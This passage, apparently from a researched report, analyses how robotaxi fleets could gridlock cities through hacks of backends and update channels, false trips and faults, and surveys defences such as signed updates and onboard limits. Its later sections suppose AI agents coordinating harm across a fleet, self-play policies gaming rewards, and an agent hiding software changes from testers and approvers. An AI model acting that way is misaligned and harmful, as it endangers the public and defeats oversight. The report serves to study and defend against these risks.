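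Stopped cars can block individual streets without reaching the threshold for blocking the whole city. One car can close a narrow street, and the number of closed streets grows roughly in proportion to the number of stopped cars. If 400 of 1,200 stopped cars were on single-lane streets, they could close up to 400 streets. Even a few cars can do harm if they stop in the wrong places, as when individual Waymo cars held up fire crews during the December blackout.

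Street layout matters too. Peter Yunker, who co-led the Manhattan study, told Georgia Tech that a grid gives drivers many routes to the same place. He expects hackers could do more harm in cities without large grids, such as Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles.

How long the blockage lasts depends on whether the cars can leave by themselves. The Manhattan model describes the streets just after the cars stop and does not include towing. In the December blackout, most cars eventually drove on. If a fault left all 1,200 cars unable to move, 30 crews each clearing two cars an hour would need 20 hours, or longer if the blocked traffic delayed them.

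### Jams that spread below the threshold

A closed road can also block other streets, because the queue behind it can reach the previous junction. The Manhattan model leaves out this spillover. Yunker said that including it would probably reduce the number of cars needed significantly, and the group later described its estimate as an upper bound.

When Vivek and colleagues simulated a Manhattan-like grid over time, they found that traffic slowed even below the threshold. They later studied grids of one-lane roads and reported in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles* that even a small fraction of stopped cars causes significant gridlock if enough time passes. One-lane roads are the worst case because a single stopped car closes each one, but the result shows that the disruption depends on how long cars stay stopped as well as on their density.

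Vivek (2021), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, describes the growth of such a jam with an equation:

dN/dt = r × B(N) × [1 − (N/K)²]

N is the number of cars in the jam, r is the rate at which new cars start trips, K is the number of cars the streets can hold, and B(N) is the share of routes the jam blocks. The jam grows faster as it blocks more routes, then more slowly as the streets fill up.

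A small simulated grid has 80 roads, and an average trip uses five of them. One closed road blocks about 6 percent of routes. Each road holds 25 cars, so once 100 cars have queued, the jam has filled four more roads. The share of blocked routes is then 1 − (1 − 5/80)^5, or about 28 percent. Vivek found that this equation agreed well with simulations of similar grids.

He then applied it to Boston, using mobile phone data on trips in the morning rush hour and assuming that drivers take the fastest route. Almost 80 percent of the routes passed through just 5 percent of the intersections, and 10 percent passed through a single one. In the model, stopped cars filled half of Boston's road capacity within two to four hours, depending on how many important intersections closed at the start. Closing more than 5 percent of them made little difference to how quickly the roads filled.

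These times are pessimistic. The equation adds every driver with a blocked route to the jam, but many real drivers would turn around, take another street or stay at home once they heard the news. It also has cars arriving at the rush-hour rate for hours and leaves the original blockage in place. The finding that a few intersections carry most of the traffic is more reliable, because it depends on where people travel and not on how the jam grows.

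Research on Shanghai also suggests that particular places matter. AIP Publishing's *Cascading Failures in Urban Traffic Systems Tied to Hidden Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a study that used a modified percolation theory to predict when the city's road system would fail completely. On a smaller scale, *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates false information sent to one vehicle or to a platoon, a group of vehicles that travel close together. This can help explain how an attack disrupts traffic flow, but not how many stopped cars would block a city.

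Vivek does not say how many cars it would take to close Boston's most important intersections. In a city with 10,000 intersections, the most important 5 percent would be 500. If four stopped cars could close each one, 2,000 cars would be enough, compared with the tens of thousands needed if they stopped at random. Waymo already has more than 1,000 cars in the Bay Area. The 2,000 figure is a rough estimate and could easily be too low, because many of Boston's most important intersections are near highways and major streets, and those may take more than four cars to close. An accidental fault would also be unlikely to leave cars at exactly the right 500 intersections, so someone would have to choose where they stopped.

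## Could an attacker take over a fleet?

An attacker who wanted to stop an operator's robotaxis at particular intersections would gain more from breaking into the backend than into any single car. Hacking one car gives control of only that car, while the backend sends trips and instructions to the whole fleet, and the update channel can replace the software that drives it. The cars must accept these messages for the service to run, so an attacker who can send messages in the operator's name has the operator's authority over the fleet.

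Attacks on individual cars are hard to scale. Researchers from PCA Cyber Security tracked a Volkswagen ID.4, recorded a conversation inside it and operated its wipers and sunroof, according to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen*. Hundreds of thousands of cars needed a fix, but an attacker would have had to get within Bluetooth range of each one.

Remote services don't have this limit, and they account for a growing share of known weaknesses. Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) describes how Srijita Basu and colleagues in Gothenburg studied 413 flaws in vehicle software from 2022 to 2024. The share in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade. Some of that rise may come from researchers looking harder at these systems.

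### What an attacker could gain

An attacker might track vehicles, send them on false trips, immobilise them or control how they move. People have done all four to real vehicles, but only some of these attacks have affected many vehicles at once.

| Type of access | Shown on real vehicles | Shown on many vehicles at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Yes | Researchers had the access but tested it only with owners' consent |
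| False trips | Yes | Yes, with human-driven taxis and, without any hacking, robotaxis |
| Immobilisation | Yes | Yes, with private cars that depended on a remote service, but not with robotaxis |
| Control of motion | Yes | No |

Stopping a car is much easier than steering it. A single command may be enough to stop a car, and some cars stop by themselves when an expected signal fails to arrive. Steering requires a stream of commands that fit the road ahead. To steer 1,000 robotaxis remotely, an attacker would need 1,000 video feeds and 1,000 drivers, or software that could do the drivers' job despite the network delay. The attacker could instead change the driving software inside the cars, but would need control of the update channel to do so.

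### Control of one car at a time

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired journalist drove it on a highway. They stopped the accelerator from working and later, in a car park, disabled the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. They got in through the entertainment system, which was not properly separated from the controls.

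Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days and mailed their owners a USB stick with the corrected software. The recall shows how many vehicles had the weakness, but the demonstration involved only one.

A later case came closer to a fleet attack because it began with the remote services. In 2025, the security company Kaspersky audited an unnamed carmaker and got in through a contractor's systems, according to Gadget's *Kaspersky exposes car takeover flaw* (2025). From there, its researchers reached the system that communicates with the cars, which gave them access to the engine and transmission. An attacker could have forced a gear change or shut off the engine while a car was moving. Kaspersky's Artem Zinenko said that one weak link at a contractor could compromise all the connected vehicles. He inferred this from the access his team had, without a test on many cars.

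Other researchers gained wide access but less control. Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password* reports that Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found that two carmakers' apps used the same supplier's login platform, and that both installations had the same basic weakness. They could do anything an owner's app could, such as locate a car, unlock it, and start or stop its engine, but they could not steer, brake or accelerate it. They carried out the full attack in February 2026 only on cars whose owners had agreed to it, according to NTV's *İki otomobil markasında güvenlik açığı* (2026).

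The carmakers fixed the flaw about two hours after learning of it, whereas Volkswagen took 18 months to begin sending out its fix. A company can fix a flaw in a server in one place, but a flaw in the cars remains until each car has new software. The flaws that expose the most vehicles may therefore be the quickest to fix, if the company learns of them before an attacker uses them.

### False trips

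Elon Musk warned in 2017 that fleet-wide hacks were among the greatest security threats to connected vehicles, a remark that Vivek cites in his study of Boston. Speaking to American state governors in Rhode Island, Musk gave the example of a prankster sending every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island. He said people in the car should always be able to override it. But an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to do so, and even a passenger may have no steering wheel or pedals.

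Attackers did something similar to human taxi drivers on 1 September 2022. They placed false orders through Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, and sent drivers to the same part of western Moscow. In a statement quoted by Newsweek, Yandex put the number at "several dozen drivers". *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* (Holroyd, 2022) reports hundreds. Yandex promised compensation to drivers stuck for at least 40 minutes, while Forbes reported that the jam lasted more than two hours. The group Anonymous claimed responsibility.

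The attackers used the app to send drivers to the false address, without touching the taxis' controls. A robotaxi would also go where the app sent it. A human driver who sees 30 other taxis at the address may work out what has happened and leave, but a robotaxi with a valid trip would not detect the problem unless its operator had programmed it to check for such crowds.

People have disrupted Waymo's service in San Francisco without any hacking. In July 2025, a prankster named Riley Walz gathered 50 people at a dead-end street, and all of them ordered a Waymo at the same time. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) reports that the cars piled up and that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Nobody got in, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025), or about $250 in total.

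Encryption and passwords cannot prevent this kind of attack, because every order is genuine. The operator has to notice that too many cars are heading for one place and refuse further trips there. After the Moscow attack, Yandex said it had improved its system for detecting such orders. The same check would limit an intruder in the booking system, if it ran somewhere the intruder could not switch it off.

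A false trip is also the simplest way to choose where cars stop. An attacker who combined false trips with a later loss of service could leave cars at important intersections instead of random points.

### Attacks that left cars unable to drive

In March 2026, a cyberattack on Intoxalock, an American company that makes breath-test devices for cars, left thousands of people unable to drive, according to Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026). Courts order drivers to install the devices after drink-driving convictions, and the car won't start unless the driver passes the test. Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck*, which quotes Wired, reports 150,000 daily users, but only some of them were stranded.

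The attack blocked Intoxalock's backend, and devices that could not reach it kept cars from starting. The attacker did not need to send a harmful command to any car. Phil Koopman had described almost the same failure two years earlier, in his example of a cloud sobriety check.

Two months before that, attackers had hit Delta, a Russian company that provides alarms for homes and vehicles. *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted*, published by The Record, says customers reported that car doors locked unexpectedly and engines shut down while cars were moving. The Record could not verify these accounts, and Delta confirmed the attack but not these effects. If the accounts are accurate, the attack put people in physical danger even though the attackers did not steer any cars.

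From the outside, an accident can look like an attack. Hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working from late November 2025 after their satellite security units malfunctioned. These anti-theft units could cut off the fuel if they lost their connection, so the cars' safety depended on that connection. ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) notes that nobody had confirmed an attack, although dealers would not rule one out.

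By late November 2026, no attacker was publicly known to have taken over a robotaxi fleet. The stoppage in Wuhan, which is still unexplained, is the obvious incident to suspect, but no public evidence points to an attack.

### The buses in the mountain

In 2025, before anything had gone wrong, the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter had experts examine two electric buses for this kind of risk. They did this inside a mountain to isolate the buses from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power control system through a mobile connection, so in theory the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable. Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz.

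Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it updates buses only with the operator's approval and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. Yutong's account conflicts with Ruter's over the power system, but Ruter described what the connection would allow, while Yutong mostly described how it uses the connection. An operator worried about a stolen password or a hostile government needs to know both.

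Ruter did not find evidence of sabotage. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (2025) notes that the systems were not concealed, whereas one would expect a device for disabling the bus to be hidden. The access was through an ordinary update channel like those in almost every new car. The VDL bus had no such channel, so it avoided this risk but could not receive security fixes wirelessly.

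Ruter could easily isolate the Yutong bus because only one connection linked its critical functions to the outside. Ruter began installing a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that its staff can examine updates before they reach the bus, and it planned firewalls under local control. It warned that later generations of buses would be more integrated and harder to secure. Robotaxis are already at that stage, because their driving systems need frequent contact with the outside to work.

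### How a car can reject a malicious update

The basic defence is to sign software updates. Before releasing an update, the developer runs the file through a mathematical function that reduces it to a short number, called a hash. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The developer then signs the hash with a private key, a number that only the developer holds. Each car carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The car calculates the hash of the file it receives and installs the file only if the signature matches that hash.

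Checking an update's signature stops someone who intercepts the update on its way to the car, but not someone who steals the private key, because a signature made with the stolen key also passes the check. If one key can approve software for the whole fleet, that key is itself a shared point of failure.

Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute designed Uptane to deal with this problem, and presented it in 2017. Uptane divides the authority between two stores of signed information:

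- The image repository lists every piece of software that the developer has approved. The developer keeps its most important keys offline and connects them only to approve a release.
- The director repository decides which of these pieces a particular car should install. It has to answer cars all day, so its keys are on a computer connected to the network, where a thief can reach them more easily.

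A car that performs Uptane's full check downloads the instructions from the director, looks up the same file in the image repository and compares the two descriptions. It installs the file only if the descriptions match and the signatures on both are valid. An attacker who steals the director's key can therefore tell a car to install only software that is already approved in the image repository. Stealing an image repository key lets an attacker add a malicious file to the approved software, but not direct any car to install it.

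Attackers could also do harm with genuine software, for example by sending a car an old version with a known weakness. Uptane therefore gives each set of instructions a version number and an expiry date. The car rejects anything older than what it already has and can detect if someone is withholding new information. Uptane also lets a developer replace stolen keys and require several people's signatures for one approval.

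The benefit of a second key depends on how separate the two keys are. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 100 chance each year of obtaining the director's key and the same chance of obtaining the image key. If the two thefts are independent, the chance of losing both keys is 1 in 10,000. If one administrator's login opens both systems, the chance is close to 1 in 100, and the second key adds almost no protection.

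Small computers inside a car may also lack the processing power for the full check. Uptane lets them verify only the director's signature and rely on a stronger computer in the car for the rest, so they are less protected if an attacker has compromised that computer.

A signature proves who approved a file, not that the file is safe. An employee with the right permissions could approve malicious code, or an intruder could add it to the software before the developer signs it. Intruders added code this way at the American company SolarWinds in 2020, and its customers installed a properly signed update with a hidden way in. Uptane cannot detect malicious code that has been properly signed, and it does not cover messages other than updates, such as trip assignments and remote advice.

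### Limits inside the car

For messages other than updates, the car needs its own rules about which requests it will follow. A Waymo car can reject remote advice, and Aurora's trucks have no remote steering for an intruder to misuse. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 miles an hour. If the car itself enforces that limit, an intruder in the remote driving system could still block a street or hit someone at low speed, but could not drive the car down a freeway.

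Tesla describes this protection in more absolute terms. Tesla executive Lars Moravy said that the controls for going, stopping and steering were in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that staff can drive the car remotely. He may have meant that outside commands must pass through other software first, which would be useful protection but weaker than he described. Tesla also pays hackers to try to break into its vehicles, so it does not rely on the design alone.

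An attacker who can replace a vehicle's driving software can also remove the onboard limits that software enforces, such as a maximum speed. The update channel is therefore more dangerous than the command channel, and engineers have reason to put the most important limits on a separate computer that ordinary updates cannot change.

Separate networks inside the car serve the same purpose. A gateway between the entertainment system and the controls can pass the few messages the controls need and block everything else. The Jeep demonstration showed the need for this in 2015, but Chip.pl reports that poor separation still recurs a decade later. A robotaxi's driving system cannot be completely isolated because it has to receive trips and maps.

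The backend needs separation too. If each city's cars accept instructions only from that city's servers, which have their own keys, an attacker who breaks into one city's servers can control only that city's cars. This separation costs money and makes the fleet harder to run, because the operator gives up a uniform system that is easier to manage, though also easier to attack.

City authorities could also monitor traffic from outside the fleet for signs of an attack. Vivek proposes combining live traffic speeds, incident reports and social media, and giving more weight to trouble near the most important intersections. He applied part of this idea to one day of Boston traffic in November 2020 and found the expected peaks at rush hour. This provides a baseline for normal days, but he had no data from an attack to test whether the method would recognise one.

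### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, which applies in Europe, Japan and many other markets, makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a new type of vehicle. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, which is its organised process for finding and handling risks over a vehicle's whole life. It must then show for each vehicle type that it has assessed the risks, including those from its suppliers, and tested its protections. After the sale, it must monitor for attacks, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through backend servers and corrupted updates.

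ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, describes how to do much of this work. Engineers identify what an attacker might target, how the attack could happen and what damage it could cause. They rate the severity of the damage and the difficulty of the attack, combine the two ratings into a level of risk, and decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept that risk. The standard does not require a particular technology, so a company can comply with or without Uptane.

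The standard has two gaps for fleets. It covers the vehicle's electronic systems but not the backend, although engineers may take the backend into account. Its safety ratings measure how badly a person could be hurt, so an attack on one car may receive the same rating as the same attack on 4,000 unless the company adds a measure of scale.

The United States has not adopted UN Regulation 155, and its federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. According to Hong, California does require operators to show that they can monitor and update their fleets safely and follow the federal guidance.

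American policy has focused on who supplies the technology. A January 2025 Department of Commerce rule bars the import and sale of connected passenger vehicles whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The concern is that a foreign government could order a supplier to misuse its legitimate access. Checking signatures would not help in that case, because the signatures would be genuine.

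The rule would not stop an attacker who steals an American company's keys. It also excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it would not cover a full-size bus like the one Ruter tested.

### Collisions or a standstill?

An attacker could in principle cause mass collisions. In the Jeep and Kaspersky cases, outsiders reached a car's controls remotely. A malicious update would go further by replacing the software that drives the car. The new software could ignore pedestrians or disable the checks that prevent a crash, and because the cars in a fleet are nearly identical, the attacker would have to develop it only once. Louay Abdelkader of QNX told Hong that AI now helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses far faster. QNX sells vehicle software, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but AI could plausibly have this effect even when people, rather than autonomous AI agents, direct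 the attack.

An attacker would still have to gain control of the release process, write software that works in the cars, and get it past the operator's tests. The attack would also take time. Waymo took 12 days to update 3,067 cars for the school-bus fault. At that pace, only about 8 percent of the fleet would have the malicious software after the first day, and the first crashes would give the operator a reason to stop the release. The attacker could avoid this by keeping the software inactive until most cars had it, but the operator would then have longer to find it.

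Immobilising a fleet requires none of this. An attacker can do it by breaking something, as in the attack on Intoxalock, without understanding how the cars drive. Robotaxis are easier to immobilise because they normally stop in response to many kinds of trouble. Immobilisation also suits criminals who want a ransom, since a company can restore a stopped fleet after paying, whereas a deadly attack would bring a much larger police response and leave little to ransom. Past attacks also suggest that immobilisation is more likely than mass crashes, since attackers have stopped large numbers of vehicles but there is no known case of them crashing vehicles on that scale.

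The record is weaker evidence about a government at war, which might want casualties and could spend years preparing. The time and effort required would matter less to such an attacker, and the lack of past cases may reflect a lack of motive.

The two outcomes also overlap. A car that loses power in the middle lane of a freeway can cause a crash without anyone steering it. If an attacker stopped 1,000 robotaxis at once and 5 percent of them were on fast roads, 50 cars would be stopped in fast traffic. The harm would depend on whether they could still reach the roadside. Keeping that ability in the car, where no remote command can remove it, would protect people from both the more likely attack and an ordinary outage.

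## Could the model itself coordinate harm across a fleet?

An attacker would bring a goal from outside, along with a way to make many cars act on it. Without an attacker, both would have to come from the AI, and coordinated harm would require five things at once:

- A goal that goes beyond the current trip, such as keeping a district closed to traffic.
- Knowledge that other vehicles run copies of the same model.
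- A way to match the vehicles' actions, either through messages or through a plan that works without them.
- Authority over where the vehicles go or how they move.
- Enough time to act before people notice and intervene.

Whether an AI meets these conditions depends on what it does. A narrow driving network only plans a path for one car, while a vision-language-action model also works with text. A company could put a general AI agent in charge of dispatch, routing or software development. The entries in this table are judgements based on how such systems work, not observations of a fleet.

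| Condition | Onboard driving network | Vision-language-action model | General agent that helps run the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal beyond the trip | Ordinary training gives it none | Can represent one, but driving doesn't require it | Comes with the job |
| Knowledge of other copies | None needed, though it may learn how copies react | May have it from training text | Has data on the whole fleet |
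| Way to match actions | What the cars see and hear of each other, or a built-in plan | The same, plus written messages if the operator allows them | The backend or the update channel |
| Authority | One car, within onboard limits | One car, within onboard limits | Many cars' destinations, or the driving software itself |
| Time before people notice | Under an hour for an obvious stoppage | Under an hour for an obvious stoppage | Possibly weeks for a small change to the software |

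### What an onboard driving network lacks

Developers train an onboard network to produce a good path for the next few moments by having it imitate recorded drivers, earn rewards in a simulator, or both. Neither method rewards a plan for the whole city, but training can still produce behaviour that the developers did not want. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies (rules that turn what a car observes into an action) intended for Tartu, Estonia. The policies learned by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive the cars in a simulation and improve through practice. They ignored stop signs and found unintended ways to collect reward at traffic-light stop lines. These failures matter for safety, but each involved a sign or line in front of one car rather than traffic across a city.

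The same experiment shows how a network can come to depend on its copies without any concept of them. The Tartu policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, probably because every other car in training was a copy that gave way predictably. They also got through junctions without collisions in constructed scenarios, so copies can coordinate locally without sending messages. Relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate could be dangerous on real streets. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

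Sharing a policy does not automatically make cars better at working together. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a policy while it drove one simulated car with training it while it also drove up to ten neighbouring cars. On average, the second method worked about as well as the first, with no consistent advantage. The tests measured ordinary driving, so they can't show whether copies of a policy would cooperate to cause harm.

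Distant cars receive different images, so identical networks do not make them act together. However, they could coordinate without messages if every copy already contained the same plan, such as to drive at noon to one of ten bridges, chosen at random by each car, and stop there. If 200 cars followed this plan, each bridge would get 20 of them on average, and the chance that any bridge would get fewer than four is about 1 in 70,000. The lack of a radio link between cars is therefore weak protection. The stronger protections are that nothing in ordinary training would put such a plan into the network and that the backend, not the driving network, chooses the destination.

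The network's authority is also limited to one car. A validation layer like Waymo's should be better at blocking a path into a pedestrian than at preventing a needless stop, because stopping is often legal and safe. If many cars stopped, people would notice quickly. In the December blackout, Waymo suspended its rides about an hour after requests for help surged. That is still enough time for stopped cars to delay an ambulance, and a collision takes only seconds.

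### What language adds

A vision-language-action model has fewer of these limits. Its training text may well describe robotaxi companies, so the model could encode the fact that one model drives many cars. It can also process written instructions, so an operator can more easily give it a goal that covers several trips or connect it to messages from other vehicles.

A driving model could have information about the copies of itself in other vehicles without that information affecting how it drives, just as a language model can describe a bank robbery without any tendency to commit one. The risk of coordinated harm would grow if training rewarded the model for results across many vehicles, because using that information could then increase its reward.

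The risk also depends on how the developer installs the model. Waymo's cars run small student networks, which are trained to imitate a larger teacher model. A student that learns only to reproduce driving decisions probably keeps less of its teacher's general knowledge, though it could keep some. A single network that reads instructions, reasons about them and steers would meet more of the conditions for coordinated harm.

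### When identical cars get in each other's way

Cars that share a policy can disturb each other even if none of them has a goal that involves the others. In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars kept residents of a San Francisco apartment building awake by honking at each other in the car park next door (Los Angeles Times, *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024). A safety feature made each car sound its horn when another vehicle reversed towards it. According to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*, this set off chain reactions among the cars parked there overnight.

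The feature makes sense on a street, where the reversing vehicle usually has a driver who can hear the horn. In a car park full of empty robotaxis, the horns woke neighbours without alerting any driver. The fault was also hard to correct. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that it began on 28 July and continued after at least two software updates.

In May 2026, empty Waymo cars drove one after another into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, turned round and left. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reported that videos showed more than a dozen of them. Fox News' *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood, circling cul-de-sacs and alarming families* reported that one resident estimated 50 had come through in an hour, and that several backed up when a neighbour tried to block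 the way. Waymo said it had worked with its fleet partner to address "this routing behavior", but did not explain the cause. The company positions waiting cars near places with high demand, so a plausible explanation is that one routing rule kept sending cars to the same street.

Other encounters blocked traffic. In December 2025, two Waymo cars touched at low speed while turning round on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past them, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral*. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymo cars behind one van in the same city, apparently because none would cross a double solid line to pass it. Motor1 reported that three Waymo cars in Atlanta stopped at a flashing red light, one in each of three lanes, and nobody could get around them. Because a stop line brings cars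 level with each other, they can block a road there without the chance alignment that the Manhattan model assumes. The accounts of the van and the flashing light rest on videos that drivers or bystanders shared, so the causes are uncertain.

### Deadlocks and captured junctions

In a deadlock, each vehicle is waiting for another. *A-DRIVE* (2022) explains that deadlocks can occur even if the rules for cooperation work properly. At a large junction or on a long single-track road, vehicles may be too far apart to detect each other until they are stuck. A fault in a car's control, communication or positioning can also leave it stopped in the wrong place.

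Cars can deadlock in a cycle, with car A yielding to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) notes that human drivers usually solve this by edging forward to see whether the others will let them go. Similarly, when all the simulated cars in a conflict have stopped and none plans to move, the paper's algorithm assigns each a probability of moving slightly.

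The randomness is useful because identical cars in identical positions otherwise make identical choices. Suppose that four cars are waiting and each tries to go in any given second with probability q. The probability that exactly one tries is

4q(1−q)³

If q is 0, all four cars wait forever, and if q is 1, they all try to go at once, so the probability that exactly one car goes is zero in both cases. The best value is q = 1/4, which raises that probability to about 42 percent, so one car goes after two or three seconds on average. Real cars are rarely in perfectly symmetrical positions, and small differences usually settle who goes first.

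Even if the cars keep moving, they may share a junction badly. *Emergent Crossing Regimes of Identical Autonomous Vehicles at an Uncontrolled Intersection* (2021) simulated two streams of identical cars crossing at a junction without traffic lights. In light traffic, the cars hardly affected each other. In heavier traffic, one stream tended to dominate, but cars in the other could still cross through gaps. Above 20 vehicles per kilometre, one stream took over the junction completely and the other stood still. This resulted from the interaction of the cars' individual rules, none of which told a car to shut out the other stream.

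Cars may also perform badly among copies of themselves because their designers expected them to drive among other kinds of driver. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019) tested two types of simulated driver. Level-2 drivers assumed that everyone else was a simpler level-1 driver. They succeeded least often when all the cars around them were also level-2, since the assumption was then wrong about every other car. A robotaxi developer could make a similar mistake by testing a car mostly among human drivers and then filling a district with copies of it.

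Shared rules can also help. In *Rules of the Road* (2020), every simulated car followed one protocol, and there were no collisions or deadlocks in 100 runs on each of three maps. The proof that cars will keep making progress covers only sparse traffic, though the simulations included denser traffic. Only 36 to 77 percent of cars, depending on the map, reached their destinations before the runs ended, although some had entered late. In a 2017 model by Vivek and colleagues, replacing all human drivers with autonomous cars raised peak traffic flow by nearly 20 percent. The autonomous cars all preferred the same speed, but they also reacted in 0.1 seconds instead of 2, so quick reactions rather than uniformity may account for much of that gain.

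### Congestion from identical routes

Cars can cause congestion well beyond any single junction by all choosing the same route. Suppose that 1,000 cars have to cross a river by one of two bridges, and that crossing takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on the bridge. If the cars divide equally, each takes 20 minutes to cross. If they all receive the same report that the north bridge is clear and all choose it, each takes 30 minutes while the south bridge is empty. After the next report, they all choose the south bridge, and the jam moves there.

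A backend can avoid unintended congestion by counting the cars it has already sent to each bridge, so central routing is a sensible remedy. *Emergent Crossing Regimes* likewise suggests that a central controller might manage busy junctions. But central routing also gives one system data on the whole fleet and authority over it, which are two of the conditions for coordinated harm.

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) found in simulation that the effect of autonomous vehicles on other drivers varied greatly with the reward used to train the vehicles' routing. The study simulated a city in which people chose the quickest routes they could find, then replaced a third of the drivers with autonomous vehicles that learned their routes by trial and error. The vehicles learned from one of six kinds of reward, which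 made their behaviour selfish, collaborative, competitive, social, altruistic or malicious.

The malicious vehicles are evidence that a harmful goal can shape a fleet's routes without anyone taking over the steering. The researchers chose that goal, so the vehicles are not evidence that one would appear by itself. A company might also choose a selfish goal, such as quick trips for its own passengers even if other people are worse off, for commercial reasons. *RouteRL* (2025), which presents software for this kind of simulation, lists as an open question whether collective fleets could exploit human drivers.

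### What would change if a general agent ran the fleet?

Amazon has taken a step towards AI models of whole fleets, though in warehouses. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four general models that Amazon Robotics trained to predict robots' movements, using movement data from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. A central coordinator assigns the robots' tasks, and interactions among hundreds of robots produce congestion, deadlocks and waves of stop-and-go traffic. Amazon hopes to use the models later to forecast congestion, adapt routes and reschedule work.

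The most accurate DeepFleet model overall predicted each robot's next action from the 30 nearest robots and the objects and markers around it. In predictions run 60 seconds ahead, its error in the share of time that robots lost to congestion was 3.4 percent. A model nine times as large, which treated the whole floor as an image, had an error of 187 percent. The models differed in training data as well as size, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that a model can learn much about how a crowd of robots behaves from local information. DeepFleet predicts movements but does not command them, so it meets the knowledge condition but not the authority condition.

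Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has proposed giving a general model a larger role. On an earnings call on 28 January 2026, he said that Grok, the language model from his company xAI, would help manage an autonomous fleet efficiently. He imagined a fleet of tens of millions of vehicles and expected Grok to do far better than hand-written rules, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). He also compared Grok's possible role among Tesla's humanoid robots to an orchestra conductor's.

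This was a statement about the future. On the same call, Musk said that well over 500 Tesla robotaxis were carrying paying customers. Tesla's finance chief said that its vehicles already used Grok, but Fortune (2026) describes Grok as a chatbot, and a chatbot in a car does not manage a fleet. Fortune also notes that Musk has fallen far behind on his earlier promises about autonomy. His remarks are good evidence of what one company is considering, but not of what it will do or when.

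The job of dispatching or routing a fleet would give an agent a goal beyond any single trip, such as keeping waiting times short across a city. The agent would have data on every car and could communicate with all of them. It could gather cars in one place, withdraw them from another or send them along particular streets, but it could not steer them. Each car would still drive itself and could stop for a pedestrian.

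Such an agent could cause coordinated harm without any hostile aim. Suppose an operator tells it to cut waiting times after a concert but does not tell it to keep streets clear. The agent might fill every approach to the hall with empty cars and block ambulances. It would be coordinating the cars deliberately, but the harm would be a side effect of pursuing the operator's goal. The operator could reduce this risk by limiting how many cars the agent may send to one street.

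An agent that develops the fleet's software would not direct any car in real time, but a change it made could affect how every car drives. People would notice within minutes if 200 cars gathered outside one building, whereas a small change in how the software weighs risks could go undetected for weeks, as the school-bus fault did. That fault was accidental, and an agent that wanted to hide a change would be harder to catch, provided it could get the change past the tests and the people who approve a release.

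Nagaraj and Lee, writing about groups of general agents, argue that if agents accept information from one another, a compromised agent can persuade others as well as infect them through technical connections. Separate servers for each city would then give less protection if the dispatch agents in different cities still exchanged messages. Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish between detecting a dangerous action and making it impossible. Monitoring has to keep up as AI becomes more capable, but a system, however capable, cannot misuse an ability its designers have removed. Aurora, for example, decided to build its trucks without remote steering.

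They prove that no monitoring policy changes the probability of an irreversible disaster, assuming that nobody can intercept the irreversible action. This should not discourage operators from monitoring dispatch, because a traffic jam is reversible, and an operator who notices one early can send the cars away. The result is more relevant to a collision, which may be over before anyone can respond.

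### Evidence from AI agents outside traffic

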